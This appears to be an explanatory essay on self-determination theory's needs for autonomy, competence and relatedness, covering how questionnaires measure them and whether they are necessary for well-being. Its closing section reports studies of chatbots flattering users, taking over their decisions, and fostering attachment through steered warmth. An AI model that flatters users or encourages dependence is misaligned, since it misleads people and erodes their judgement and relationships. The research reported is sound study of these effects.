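The actual figure was 0.66, so a uniform habit of agreeing explains only about a quarter of the difference. Wording could still matter in less uniform ways. For example, people may be reluctant to agree that they feel like a failure, so both very confident and slightly unsure people answer 1.

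Frustration was also more strongly correlated with bad outcomes than satisfaction was, as SDT predicts. Its correlation with burnout was 0.51, compared with −0.37 for satisfaction. Satisfaction was more strongly correlated with good moods, at 0.64 compared with −0.52 for frustration. But burnout questionnaires, like measures of frustration, consist largely of unpleasant statements, so the same pattern could arise if some people agree with such statements more readily than others do.

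The correlation with working hours is harder to explain in this way, since a number of hours has no pleasant or unpleasant wording. Autonomy frustration correlated 0.20 with hours worked per week, while autonomy satisfaction had almost no correlation (−0.06). However, one of the four autonomy frustration statements is about pressure to do too many things, and another describes daily life as "a chain of obligations". Both are partly about workload, and none of the satisfaction statements are.

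The frustration statements therefore probably add some information, but nobody has shown that this information reflects the active blocking of a need. Until researchers test all four kinds of statement, a single score for each need, from frustrated to satisfied, seems the safer choice.

### Comparing people in different countries

In Chen and colleagues' earlier study, Belgian students had an average autonomy score of 4.15 and Chinese students an average of 3.56. The Chinese students may have felt less free, or they may have felt equally free and answered more modestly. To separate these possibilities, researchers treat each answer as the sum of three parts:

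answer = starting point + (slope × level of the need) + random error

The starting point is the answer that someone with a need level of zero would tend to give, and the slope is how much the answer rises with the level of the need. A scale has *measurement invariance* if these work in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually check this in stages:

- The same statements form the same factors in every group.
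- The slopes are also equal. Researchers can then compare how strongly the need is related to other things, such as well-being.
- The starting points are equal as well. Only then can researchers safely compare the groups' average scores.

Chen and colleagues found equal slopes in that study but allowed the starting points to differ. They could therefore compare the link between autonomy and well-being in the two countries, but the 0.59 gap between the averages does not show that the Belgians had more autonomy. If modesty lowered every Chinese answer by half a point, that would account for most of the gap.

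In October 2025, *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, by Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues, reported the largest test of the newer scale, with 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. It found the same six factors across countries, languages, genders and sexual orientations, with "partial-to-strong" invariance. Invariance is strong when both slopes and starting points match, and partial when some statements are exceptions. This is good evidence that the statements mean roughly the same thing in many places, but weaker support for ranking countries by how well they meet people's needs, because a few mismatched statements can shift an average. The data came from the International Sex Survey, and people willing to answer questions about sex may not be typical of their countries.

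The study also does little to settle the dispute over whether frustration is a separate experience. If unpleasant wording affects people the same way everywhere, the same six factors will appear in every country regardless.

### Disagreement between scales

The 2024 systematic review *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* found 31 original scales and 89 studies that adapted them. About half of the studies that introduced the original scales appeared after 2013. Of the 31 scales, 23 are based on SDT. The others include one from 1976 based on Murray's list, one with 68 statements based on Maslow's, and one that covers needs resembling SDT's as well as meaning and detachment from work.

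Scales based on the same list of needs may still measure different things. Some contain statements about a person's experience, such as "I feel I am very good at the things I do at work". Others contain statements about conditions meant to produce that experience, such as "People at work tell me I am good at what I do". A surgeon whose colleagues never comment on her work might agree with only the first statement, while a trainee who distrusts praise might agree with only the second. Researchers who measure only praise could therefore wrongly conclude that the surgeon's need for competence is unmet.

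Researchers also disagree about how many states a need can be in. Some have proposed a third state, "unfulfilment", for a need that is neither satisfied nor actively blocked. *Measuring Psychological Need States in Sport* tested for it in athletes and, according to the review, could not confirm that it was distinct. But *Advancing the conceptualization and measurement of psychological need states* (2020) separated the three states in employees. The new employee whose colleagues don't know him yet would be an example of unfulfilment. On a scale with only two states, his low satisfaction would look much the same if his colleagues had instead lost interest in him.

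The three needs are also more distinct in some studies than in others. In *Satisfied and Secured*, an environmental study that used Chen and colleagues' scale, scores for autonomy, competence and relatedness correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.81. The researchers merged them into one score because so much overlap makes it hard to tell which need is responsible for a result. The needs were much less closely related among the Australian school leaders. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since the environmental study combined satisfaction and frustration while Marsh and colleagues kept them apart.

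### Whether the statements measure needs or feelings

Many of the 24 statements are about feelings. "I experience a warm feeling with the people I spend time with" is partly a report of mood. "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" could appear in a depression questionnaire, and the Rosenberg self-esteem scale, which researchers often use to measure well-being, has a very similar statement. When competence frustration predicts low self-esteem, it is partly because people give similar answers to similar questions.

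Marsh and colleagues' figures suggest that the overlap may be large. Competence frustration correlated at 0.59 with symptoms of depression, and competence satisfaction correlated at 0.53 with good moods. The satisfaction or frustration of one need correlated with that of another at only 0.42 on average. So the competence score is at least as closely related to a measure of mood as to the scores for the other needs.

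SDT's defenders can reply that needs *should* be closely related to feelings, because people feel bad when their needs go unmet. That is reasonable, but a high correlation could then mean either that the theory is right or that the questionnaire measures well-being twice. Surveys that measure the two with overlapping statements are also a poor way to test whether need satisfaction causes well-being.

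Better evidence comes from studies in which people's circumstances change. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues describe one that followed 121 students through an exam period. Need frustration was highest during the exams, and need satisfaction was highest afterwards. A mood questionnaire would probably have given the same result, since most students are happier when exams are over. In a more specific experiment, 289 adolescents read about parents who made a request in a controlling, neutral or supportive way, and the controlling version led to more autonomy frustration. This suggests that answers to the autonomy statements change under pressure, as they should, although reading about a controlling parent may also put adolescents in a worse mood.

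Answers to other statements depend on what a person wants. The widower who has stopped looking for company may no longer want to belong to any group. He can truthfully give a 1 to "I feel excluded from the group I want to belong to", and the scale will count this as low frustration. A woman who has given up on everything difficult may feel competent to achieve the few goals she has left. SDT holds that people need relatedness and competence whether or not they want them, but these statements can fail to detect the unmet needs of people who have stopped wanting them. Surveys of poverty have the same problem when the widow who could never afford a holiday says she does not want one.

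People can also be wrong about their relationships. A man may be sure that his friends care about him when they only want his money. SDT defines relatedness as an experience, so his high score is correct under that definition. Doyal and Gough's list, however, requires actual close relationships, which he probably lacks. A questionnaire about his feelings cannot show whether his friends care about him, but their behaviour after he loses his money might.

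Finally, the scale has no threshold. A researcher can use the manual to calculate a relatedness score of 3.2, but not to tell whether someone with that score has enough relatedness, so nobody can calculate a shortfall. Researchers mostly report that higher scores go with greater well-being, which would also be true of many things that people merely enjoy. They could look for a level above which more relatedness brings little further benefit, as Doyal and Gough's principle would require for floor space, but they would need a measure of benefit that does not already include feeling close to people.

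### Inferring needs from text

A language model could, in principle, estimate how well someone's needs are met from what they write, without a questionnaire. Researchers would have to check the estimates, most obviously against the same person's questionnaire scores. The estimates would then have the same faults as the questionnaire. If the widower's answers hide his loneliness, a model that predicts those answers perfectly will fail to detect it.

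A model's agreement with the questionnaire could also be misleading. Among the Australian school leaders, overall need satisfaction correlated with good moods at 0.64. In a similar group, a model that detected only cheerfulness, as well as a mood questionnaire does, would also correlate with the needs questionnaire at about 0.64. Researchers could easily mistake this for success at detecting needs.

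A more demanding test would compare people in equally good moods and check whether the model can still identify whose needs are better met. The model would also have to distinguish between needs, for example by detecting that a new manager feels close to her team but doubts that she can do the job. Evidence from outside the text and the questionnaire would help too, such as whether anyone visits the widower or whether the manager's staff ignore her decisions.

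## Whether everyone has these psychological needs

SDT holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness the way they need water, which nobody stays healthy without. But most of the evidence for the theory would look much the same if these three things were helpful but not necessary, like cycling to work. People who cycle to work tend to be healthier than people who drive, and cycling is probably part of the reason, but many drivers are perfectly healthy.

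It helps to separate three claims that people often run together:

- *Association*: people who have more of something tend to have greater well-being.
- *Causation*: getting more of it raises well-being, and losing it lowers well-being.
- *Necessity*: nobody fares well without at least a minimum of it.

Cycling is associated with thriving and helps cause it, but people can thrive without cycling. Deci and Ryan claimed that autonomy, competence and relatedness are each necessary, writing that nobody thrives if any of the three is neglected.

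Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, point out that researchers have mostly tested SDT with regression, which cannot test whether a need is necessary. Regression estimates how much well-being rises on average as a need is better satisfied, and it allows one need to make up for another. In an invented example, well-being is 0.4 times the sum of a person's scores on the three needs, each from 1 to 5. Someone who scores 3 on every need has a well-being of 3.6. Someone who scores 1 for autonomy and 5 for the other two has a well-being of 4.4, which would be impossible if people needed autonomy the way they need water.

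### The link with well-being

Evidence for association is plentiful. Stanley, Schutte and Phillips (2021), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship between Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction*, combined 16 samples, with about 7,000 people, that measured positive emotions, and slightly fewer that measured negative ones. Van den Broeck and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, combined 99 studies of employees. They found these average correlations:

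| | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (Stanley and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Negative emotions (Stanley and colleagues) | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| Employees' general well-being (Van den Broeck and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Employees' life satisfaction (Van den Broeck and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Employees' burnout (Van den Broeck and colleagues) | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.32 |

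These are fairly strong links by the standards of psychology, but they have many exceptions. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 63 of every 100 people in the top half for autonomy are also in the top half for positive emotions, compared with about 37 of every 100 people in the bottom half for autonomy.

The three needs overlap, so Van den Broeck and colleagues also estimated how much each contributes to well-being. Together the needs accounted for 40% of the differences in employees' general well-being, with competence contributing 20 percentage points, autonomy 12 and relatedness 8. For life satisfaction the total was only 15%, probably because the questionnaires asked about needs at work, and people also have friends, families and hobbies. Each need helped explain every measure of well-being, except that competence added nothing for engagement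 (energy and absorption in one's work) once the researchers had allowed for the other two needs.

Personality could account for part of these correlations. In the same studies, neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood) had a correlation of −0.36 with reported autonomy and −0.39 with reported competence. If neuroticism also had a correlation of −0.5 with well-being, for example, it would create a correlation of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 between autonomy and well-being even if neither affected the other. That is about 40% of the observed 0.44.

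The size of the link also varies a great deal between studies. Stanley and colleagues estimated that 71% to 92% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. For all three needs, the link with positive emotions was stronger in samples with more women. This is consistent with SDT, in which the needs matter to everyone but not necessarily equally.

### Whether autonomy is a Western value

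Nalipay, King and Cai (2020) report that some cross-cultural researchers doubt that SDT applies outside the West. Their doubts mostly concern autonomy. Societies differ in how much they value making one's own way in life, and people in some put more weight on duty to family and harmony within a group. On this view, autonomy is a value that Americans and Europeans learn, not a need that all humans share.

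SDT's defenders reply that autonomy means willingness, not independence. A man who moves back to his village because he wants to look after his parents follows custom and gives up some independence, but he does so willingly. A student who lives alone only because her parents insist on it is independent but not autonomous in SDT's sense. If the theory is right, the man should fare better than the student, whichever country they live in.

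Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018), in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, tested whether autonomy matters less in East Asia than in the United States. Across 36 samples totalling almost 13,000 people, they found an average correlation of 0.46 between autonomy and well-being, with no reliable difference between the two regions. Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, analysed answers from 48,550 people in 27 European countries. In every country, all three needs were strongly linked to happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, and people whose needs were less satisfied had more symptoms of depression.

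This is good evidence against the view that autonomy matters only to Westerners. But the reply makes the theory's claim more modest, because it is less surprising that people everywhere do better when they act willingly than it would be if they all did better when they acted independently. The results are also associations, and an equally strong association in Seoul and Chicago doesn't rule out that some people in both cities thrive without autonomy.

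### Whether a need matters to people who do not value it

The same objection applies to individuals. Perhaps autonomy matters only to people who care about it, in which case it would be closer to a want than to a need. Researchers can test this by letting the effect of a need depend on how much a person values it:

effect of satisfaction on well-being = *b* + *c* × *V*

Here *V* is how much the person values the need, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very much). If autonomy benefits only those who value it, *b* is 0, because the effect must be 0 when *V* is 0. Under SDT, *b* must be greater than 0, and *c* can be too. With *b* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.05, the effect is 0.3 for someone who does not value autonomy at all and 0.5 for someone who values it very much, so everyone benefits, but people who value autonomy more benefit more.

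The four-country study of students that introduced the standard questionnaire found no sign that *c* differed from 0. This supports SDT, but less strongly than it might seem, because the study measured how much students wanted more of each need, and people often want more of something because they lack it. A student with close friends may value them greatly and not want more. Probably few of the students had no desire at all for closeness or freedom, so the study also provides little evidence about people like the widower who has stopped wanting company.

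### Whether satisfying a need raises well-being

Autonomy and happiness could be correlated because autonomy makes people happy, because happy people find it easier to get autonomy, or both. For example, *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024), a meta-analysis covering 126,423 people, found a correlation of 0.30 between parents' support for autonomy and their children's well-being. Children may flourish when their parents listen to them and explain rules, but parents may also find it easier to be patient with a cheerful child.

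Well-being probably raises need satisfaction to some extent. Stanley and colleagues cite the "broaden and build" theory, which holds that positive emotions lead people to explore more, take on more and spend more time with others. People who do this will tend to become more capable and make more friends. A good mood may also make existing friends seem warmer.

Harry Reis and colleagues found in 2000 that people's emotional well-being rose and fell from day to day with how well their needs were met. Because the study compared each person with themselves, a stable trait like neuroticism cannot explain the result. The study does not show whether the change in well-being or in need satisfaction came first.

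Surveys months apart can help with that. Olafsen and Marescaux (2025), in *The bare necessities*, surveyed 299 Norwegian dental hygienists, and 167 of them answered again six months later. Autonomy satisfaction in the first survey had a correlation of 0.43 with work engagement in the second, which looks like evidence that autonomy raises engagement. But engagement changed little over the six months. Its correlation with itself was 0.72, and in the first survey it already had a correlation of 0.51 with autonomy. A short calculation shows how much autonomy adds to a prediction that already uses earlier engagement:

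(0.43 − 0.51 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.51²) ≈ 0.08

So if two hygienists were equally engaged at the start and one standard deviation apart in autonomy, their engagement six months later would differ by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.11 for competence and −0.03 for relatedness. These figures could understate the effect of the needs, because autonomy may have raised engagement before the first survey, and the calculation would attribute that effect to earlier engagement. Even so, a correlation of 0.43 over time is very little evidence of cause. The published figures include needs only from the first survey, so they cannot show whether engaged hygienists later had their needs better satisfied.

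Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. Patall and colleagues (2008) combined 41 studies. In most of them, researchers gave some people a choice and others none. Choice raised intrinsic motivation, with an average correlation of 0.15, which means the average person with a choice was more motivated than about 62% of those without one. Trivial choices, such as which colour of pen to use, had the largest effect. Fong and colleagues (2019) combined 78 studies of feedback and found that people who received negative feedback were less motivated than people who received praise, with a correlation of −0.18. The difference was smaller or reversed when the criticism helped people to improve.

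An action that serves one need can work against another. Steingut and colleagues (2017) reviewed 23 experiments in which some people heard a reason for doing a task. Hearing a reason made them feel more autonomous (0.20) but slightly less competent (−0.10).

These experiments show that other people can change how free or capable someone feels, and that this affects motivation. They show less about well-being, because most measured interest in a task shortly afterwards. Being able to choose a pen may make an exercise more enjoyable without making anyone's life better. Researchers could test effects on well-being by improving people's circumstances for months and measuring their health and mood, but they cannot ethically deprive people of friends or freedom long enough to measure the harm.

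### Testing for necessity

In 2016, the methodologist Jan Dul proposed *necessary condition analysis*, which looks for combinations that never occur. If relatedness is necessary for high well-being, researchers should find nobody with little relatedness and high well-being, though they may find plenty of people with a lot of relatedness and low well-being. The following example has eight invented people, each marked by a dot:

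| Well-being | Relatedness 1 | Relatedness 2 | Relatedness 3 | Relatedness 4 | Relatedness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | | | ● | | ● |
| **4** | | ● | | | |
| **3** | ● | | | ● | |
| **2** | | ● | | | ● |
| **1** | ● | | | | |

The top left corner is empty. To measure it, researchers draw a *ceiling line* above the highest dots and work out how much of the chart lies above the line:

1. With relatedness between 1 and 2, nobody has a well-being above 3. The gap up to 5 is 2 points high and 1 wide, an area of 2.
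2. With relatedness between 2 and 3, nobody has a well-being above 4. The gap is 1 high and 1 wide, an area of 1.
3. From a relatedness of 3 upwards, somebody has reached 5, so there is no gap.
4. The whole chart is 4 high and 4 wide (from 1 to 5 each way), an area of 16.

The effect size is the empty share of the area, 3/16, or about 0.19. Dul suggests treating 0.1 or more as meaningful. The ordinary correlation between the same eight pairs of scores is 0.37, close to what Stanley and colleagues found, but it measures the overall trend rather than whether low relatedness rules out high well-being. If a contented hermit joined the sample, with a relatedness of 1 and a well-being of 5, the corner would no longer be empty and the effect size would fall to 0. In a sample of 500 people, the hermit would barely alter the correlation but would still reduce the effect size to 0.

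That sensitivity is right for a claim about everyone, since one real exception would refute it. But it is also a practical problem, because careless questionnaire answers can look just like those of a real exception, such as a hermit who is content living alone.

### What the necessity studies found

Ding and Kuvaas applied the method to 550 employees in Germany and 417 in Britain and the United States. In the second sample, they measured needs two weeks before well-being. In both samples, each need had a meaningful effect size for vigour (feeling full of energy at work), ranging from 0.16 to 0.44. The needs mattered less for life satisfaction, where most effect sizes were around 0.1.

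Several of these results depend on leaving out a few people. Ding and Kuvaas removed participants whose answers changed an effect size by at least 20%, up to 1% of a sample, and they also reported the results with everyone included:

| Need and outcome | Sample | People left out | Effect size without them | Effect size with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and intrinsic motivation | Germany | 3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
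| Relatedness and vigour | Germany | 3 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Autonomy and life satisfaction | Britain and US | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

An effect size of 0 means that somebody was in the top left corner, so one employee out of 417 had the lowest autonomy score in the sample and the highest possible life satisfaction. Ding and Kuvaas defend the removals by arguing that a theory about people can allow for a few exceptions. That is reasonable if the theory says that *almost* nobody thrives without autonomy. But Deci and Ryan thought it impossible to imagine healthy development in someone whose need for autonomy was neglected, and researchers cannot test that claim fairly if they set aside the people who seem to contradict it. The employee may not be a true exception, though, because the questionnaire asked about autonomy at work and this person may have had plenty of it at home.

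The analysis also shows the lowest score on each need that was compatible with a given level of well-being. Needs are scored from 1 to 5, and life satisfaction and vigour from 1 to 7. In the German sample, the lowest scores were as follows:

| Outcome | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction of 5 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Life satisfaction of 7 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 3 |
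| Vigour of 5 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 2.83 |
| Vigour of 7 | 4 | 4.83 | 3.83 |

Figures like these could supply the threshold that the standard questionnaire lacks, but the threshold depends heavily on the outcome. An employee could reach the sample's average life satisfaction, about 5, with a relatedness score close to the bottom of the scale. Only people with nearly perfect competence scores reached the highest level of vigour. The needs therefore look much more necessary for being at one's best at work than for being reasonably satisfied with life.

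Olafsen and Marescaux used a stricter test. They drew the ceiling line in two ways and counted a need as necessary only if both gave an effect size above 0.1 that was unlikely to be due to chance. Besides the dental hygienists, they surveyed 494 employees in Britain and the United States and 604 in two Norwegian organisations. Across the three samples they ran seven tests of well-being for each need:

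| | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction was necessary | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Low frustration was necessary | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Satisfaction of relatedness was necessary only for life satisfaction, and low frustration of relatedness was necessary only for work engagement in the British and American sample. Some of the negative results were close, however. For a sense of purpose and growth at work, relatedness satisfaction had an effect size of 0.12 with one ceiling line and 0.09 with the other, which was just too low to count.

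Olafsen and Marescaux also looked at *ill-being*, such as stress and exhaustion, and found that high levels of some problems occurred only among people whose autonomy was frustrated. That is useful for employers to know, but a need can be real even if frustrating it is not the only cause of a problem, just as food is a need even though people who eat well still fall ill.

The two teams disagree most about relatedness, perhaps because their questionnaires differed. Olafsen and Marescaux asked about closeness, such as a "warm and good feeling" with colleagues, while Ding and Kuvaas asked about matters such as feeling part of a group at work. An employee who doesn't feel part of any group will plausibly have little energy for work, while one who belongs to a group but lacks warm feelings about its members may be fine. If so, the teams disagree more about how much relatedness a workplace has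 to provide than about relatedness itself.

### What an empty corner can show

If few people in a survey report both low relatedness and high well-being, that is weaker evidence that everyone needs relatedness than it seems. Cheerful people may give high ratings both to how well their needs are met and to their lives, and gloomy people may give low ratings to both. This would produce the same pattern even if relatedness had no effect on anyone's well-being.

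The usual check against chance does not rule this out. Researchers shuffle the well-being scores among the participants thousands of times and count how often an equally large empty area appears. If it rarely does, they conclude that the one in the real data is not an accident. But shuffling destroys any link between the scores, so the test mainly shows that need satisfaction and well-being are related somehow, and an ordinary correlation also leaves fewer participants in the top left corner.

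Many samples also include few people whose needs are unmet. In the two Norwegian organisations, the average score for competence satisfaction was 6.07 out of 7, more than three standard deviations above the scale's midpoint of 4. With so few people who feel incompetent, a survey can't reliably show whether everyone who feels that way fares badly. Dropout makes this worse. Among the dental hygienists, those whose need for competence was more frustrated were less likely to answer the second survey.

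These studies also cover only people with jobs, so they leave out monks, hermits and others who might be exceptions. A better test would look for such people, confirm through interviews and observation that one of these needs really does go unmet, and assess their health without relying on their own answers.

### The evidence for each need

*Autonomy* is clearly associated with well-being in the United States, East Asia and Europe. Experiments also show that giving people choices and reasons affects their motivation, but they have not yet shown that it improves people's lives for long. The claim that everyone needs autonomy to live well is unproven. The strict version of that claim would be false if the employee who reported the lowest autonomy and the highest life satisfaction answered accurately and had no more autonomy outside work.

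*Competence* has the strongest links with emotions, and feedback experiments show that it also affects motivation. The evidence that it is necessary for well-being is also the strongest, at least at work, where hardly anyone who felt like a failure reported high well-being. Overlap between the questions about failure and mood may partly explain that result.

*Relatedness* has somewhat weaker links with well-being in most of these studies. Tang and colleagues pooled 17 studies of older people in 2020 and found that its correlation with depression was −0.17, compared with −0.37 for competence. The evidence that relatedness is necessary is patchy, but the workplace is a poor place to test this. A woman who feels no closeness to her colleagues may be close to her family, yet she would appear in a work survey as someone who does well without relatedness. Baumeister and Leary's test, whether many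 people live happy and healthy lives in isolation, would be much more informative.

Even a convincing exception would not show that these needs are mere wants, because on Colton's definition, whether a person needs something depends on how their own life would go without it. If losing all say over their work would make most people's lives unsatisfactory, then most people need some say, even if a few are content to be told what to do.

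## When people want from AI what does not meet their needs

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they or a friend was right in a quarrel probably hopes it will side with them. If it does, they get what they wanted and may rate the answer highly, but they may be no closer to making up. Developers train chatbots partly on such ratings, so it matters how often people like replies that leave a need unmet. The main studies measured things that bear on SDT's three needs, such as whether people see their own part in a quarrel, act on their own values, or feel lonely, but they did not use SDT's questionnaires.

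### Flattery and competence

AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is when people ask for advice. The study gave 11 models three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice; 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document; and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Across the three sets, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

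An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Developers have since released many newer models, so the 51% may not describe today's chatbots.

The researchers also ran three experiments on how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing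 they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery than after criticism:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

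Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these two ratings. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Yet participants rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher. Participants in the live chat also said they were more likely to use the flattering model again.

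People who are told they handled a quarrel well will probably feel effective, so a flattering chatbot could raise their competence score on an SDT questionnaire for a while. But settling a quarrel takes some understanding of what the other person minded, and the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People who are told after every quarrel that they were right may go on feeling capable until they start losing friends.

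The experiments had no neutral condition, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the imagined disputes, the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so there is some reason to think flattery made participants' judgement worse. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and the critical model condemned everyone, including any who had done nothing wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from people who felt guilty without cause. Similarly, the ratings show only that people prefer agreement to condemnation. People may like a tactful reply that explains the friend's side just as much as flattery.

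### Handing over decisions

Autonomy is at stake when people ask an AI to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for three risks:

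- *Reality distortion*: Claude confirms a false or doubtful belief, such as a user's suspicion that their family and colleagues are conspiring against them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user leaves a moral judgement to Claude, such as whether a partner is treating them badly.
- *Action distortion*: the user has Claude make choices or write messages that depend on the user's own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its answer with little or no change, and came back for the next message, often 50 to 100 times or more in one conversation.

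This may not frustrate anyone's autonomy in SDT's sense, since these users asked willingly. A shy man who sends a message that Claude wrote may be doing exactly what he wants, as may a patient who follows her doctor's advice. Sharma and colleagues ask whether deference leads people to act against their own values, and do not treat it as harmful in itself. The standard SDT questionnaire has a similar idea in the statement "I feel my choices express who I really am". Some users came to feel the reverse about messages they had sent, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

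Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 270) that a user had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% (about 720) that a user had adopted a false belief. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three risks, conversations with at least a moderate risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. But approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, and above average when they had adopted a false belief. Users therefore seem to have rated Claude lower only when they noticed the harm.

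These ratings come only from users who chose to give them. A user who asks for a finished message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, but might have been equally pleased with help in writing their own. The severity ratings are rough too. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only when the human rating was "severe".

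Users' approval does not directly determine a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of harmful replies, which suggests that the reward model's scores did not favour such replies as users' ratings did, but did little to discourage them.

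### Wanting without liking

People sometimes keep wanting a thing after they have stopped enjoying it. Psychologists call the pleasure something gives *liking* and the pull towards getting it *wanting*. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different processes in the brain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, no longer ate voluntarily. Their facial reactions to a sweet taste were still normal, which suggests they still liked it. Someone who keeps scrolling through a feed that bores them shows the opposite pattern, wanting without liking. Needs are separate from both, since a person who needs vegetables can want more crisps without enjoying them.

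*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can cause wanting and liking to diverge. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a downloadable model from Meta, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to create five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about politics.

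In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet the sadness people felt when conversations ended grew each week, especially with the warm versions, and those who had used a warm version were more interested in AI companionship in the future.

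After four weeks, the warm versions had not measurably improved emotional health or loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough that a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. A developer who compared warm and cold chatbots in a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm one a month later, and could not tell whether it did them good.

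A moderately warm version of Llama was the most engaging, and people became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some people off. When Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was about halfway between Llama's ordinary behaviour and the moderately warm version.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Sadness at the end of a conversation is a doubtful measure of wanting, since people are also sad to part from things they enjoy. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed:

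| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Wanting and liking the chatbot tended to move together. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) would have wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Only 23.0% did, so the combination that looks like growing dependence was less common than chance would predict.

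The comparison between versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to versions at random. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed signs of dependence. When people also talked about emotional matters instead of politics, the increase was about one in every 11.

Chatbots aren't the only things people feel pulled to return to, however. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

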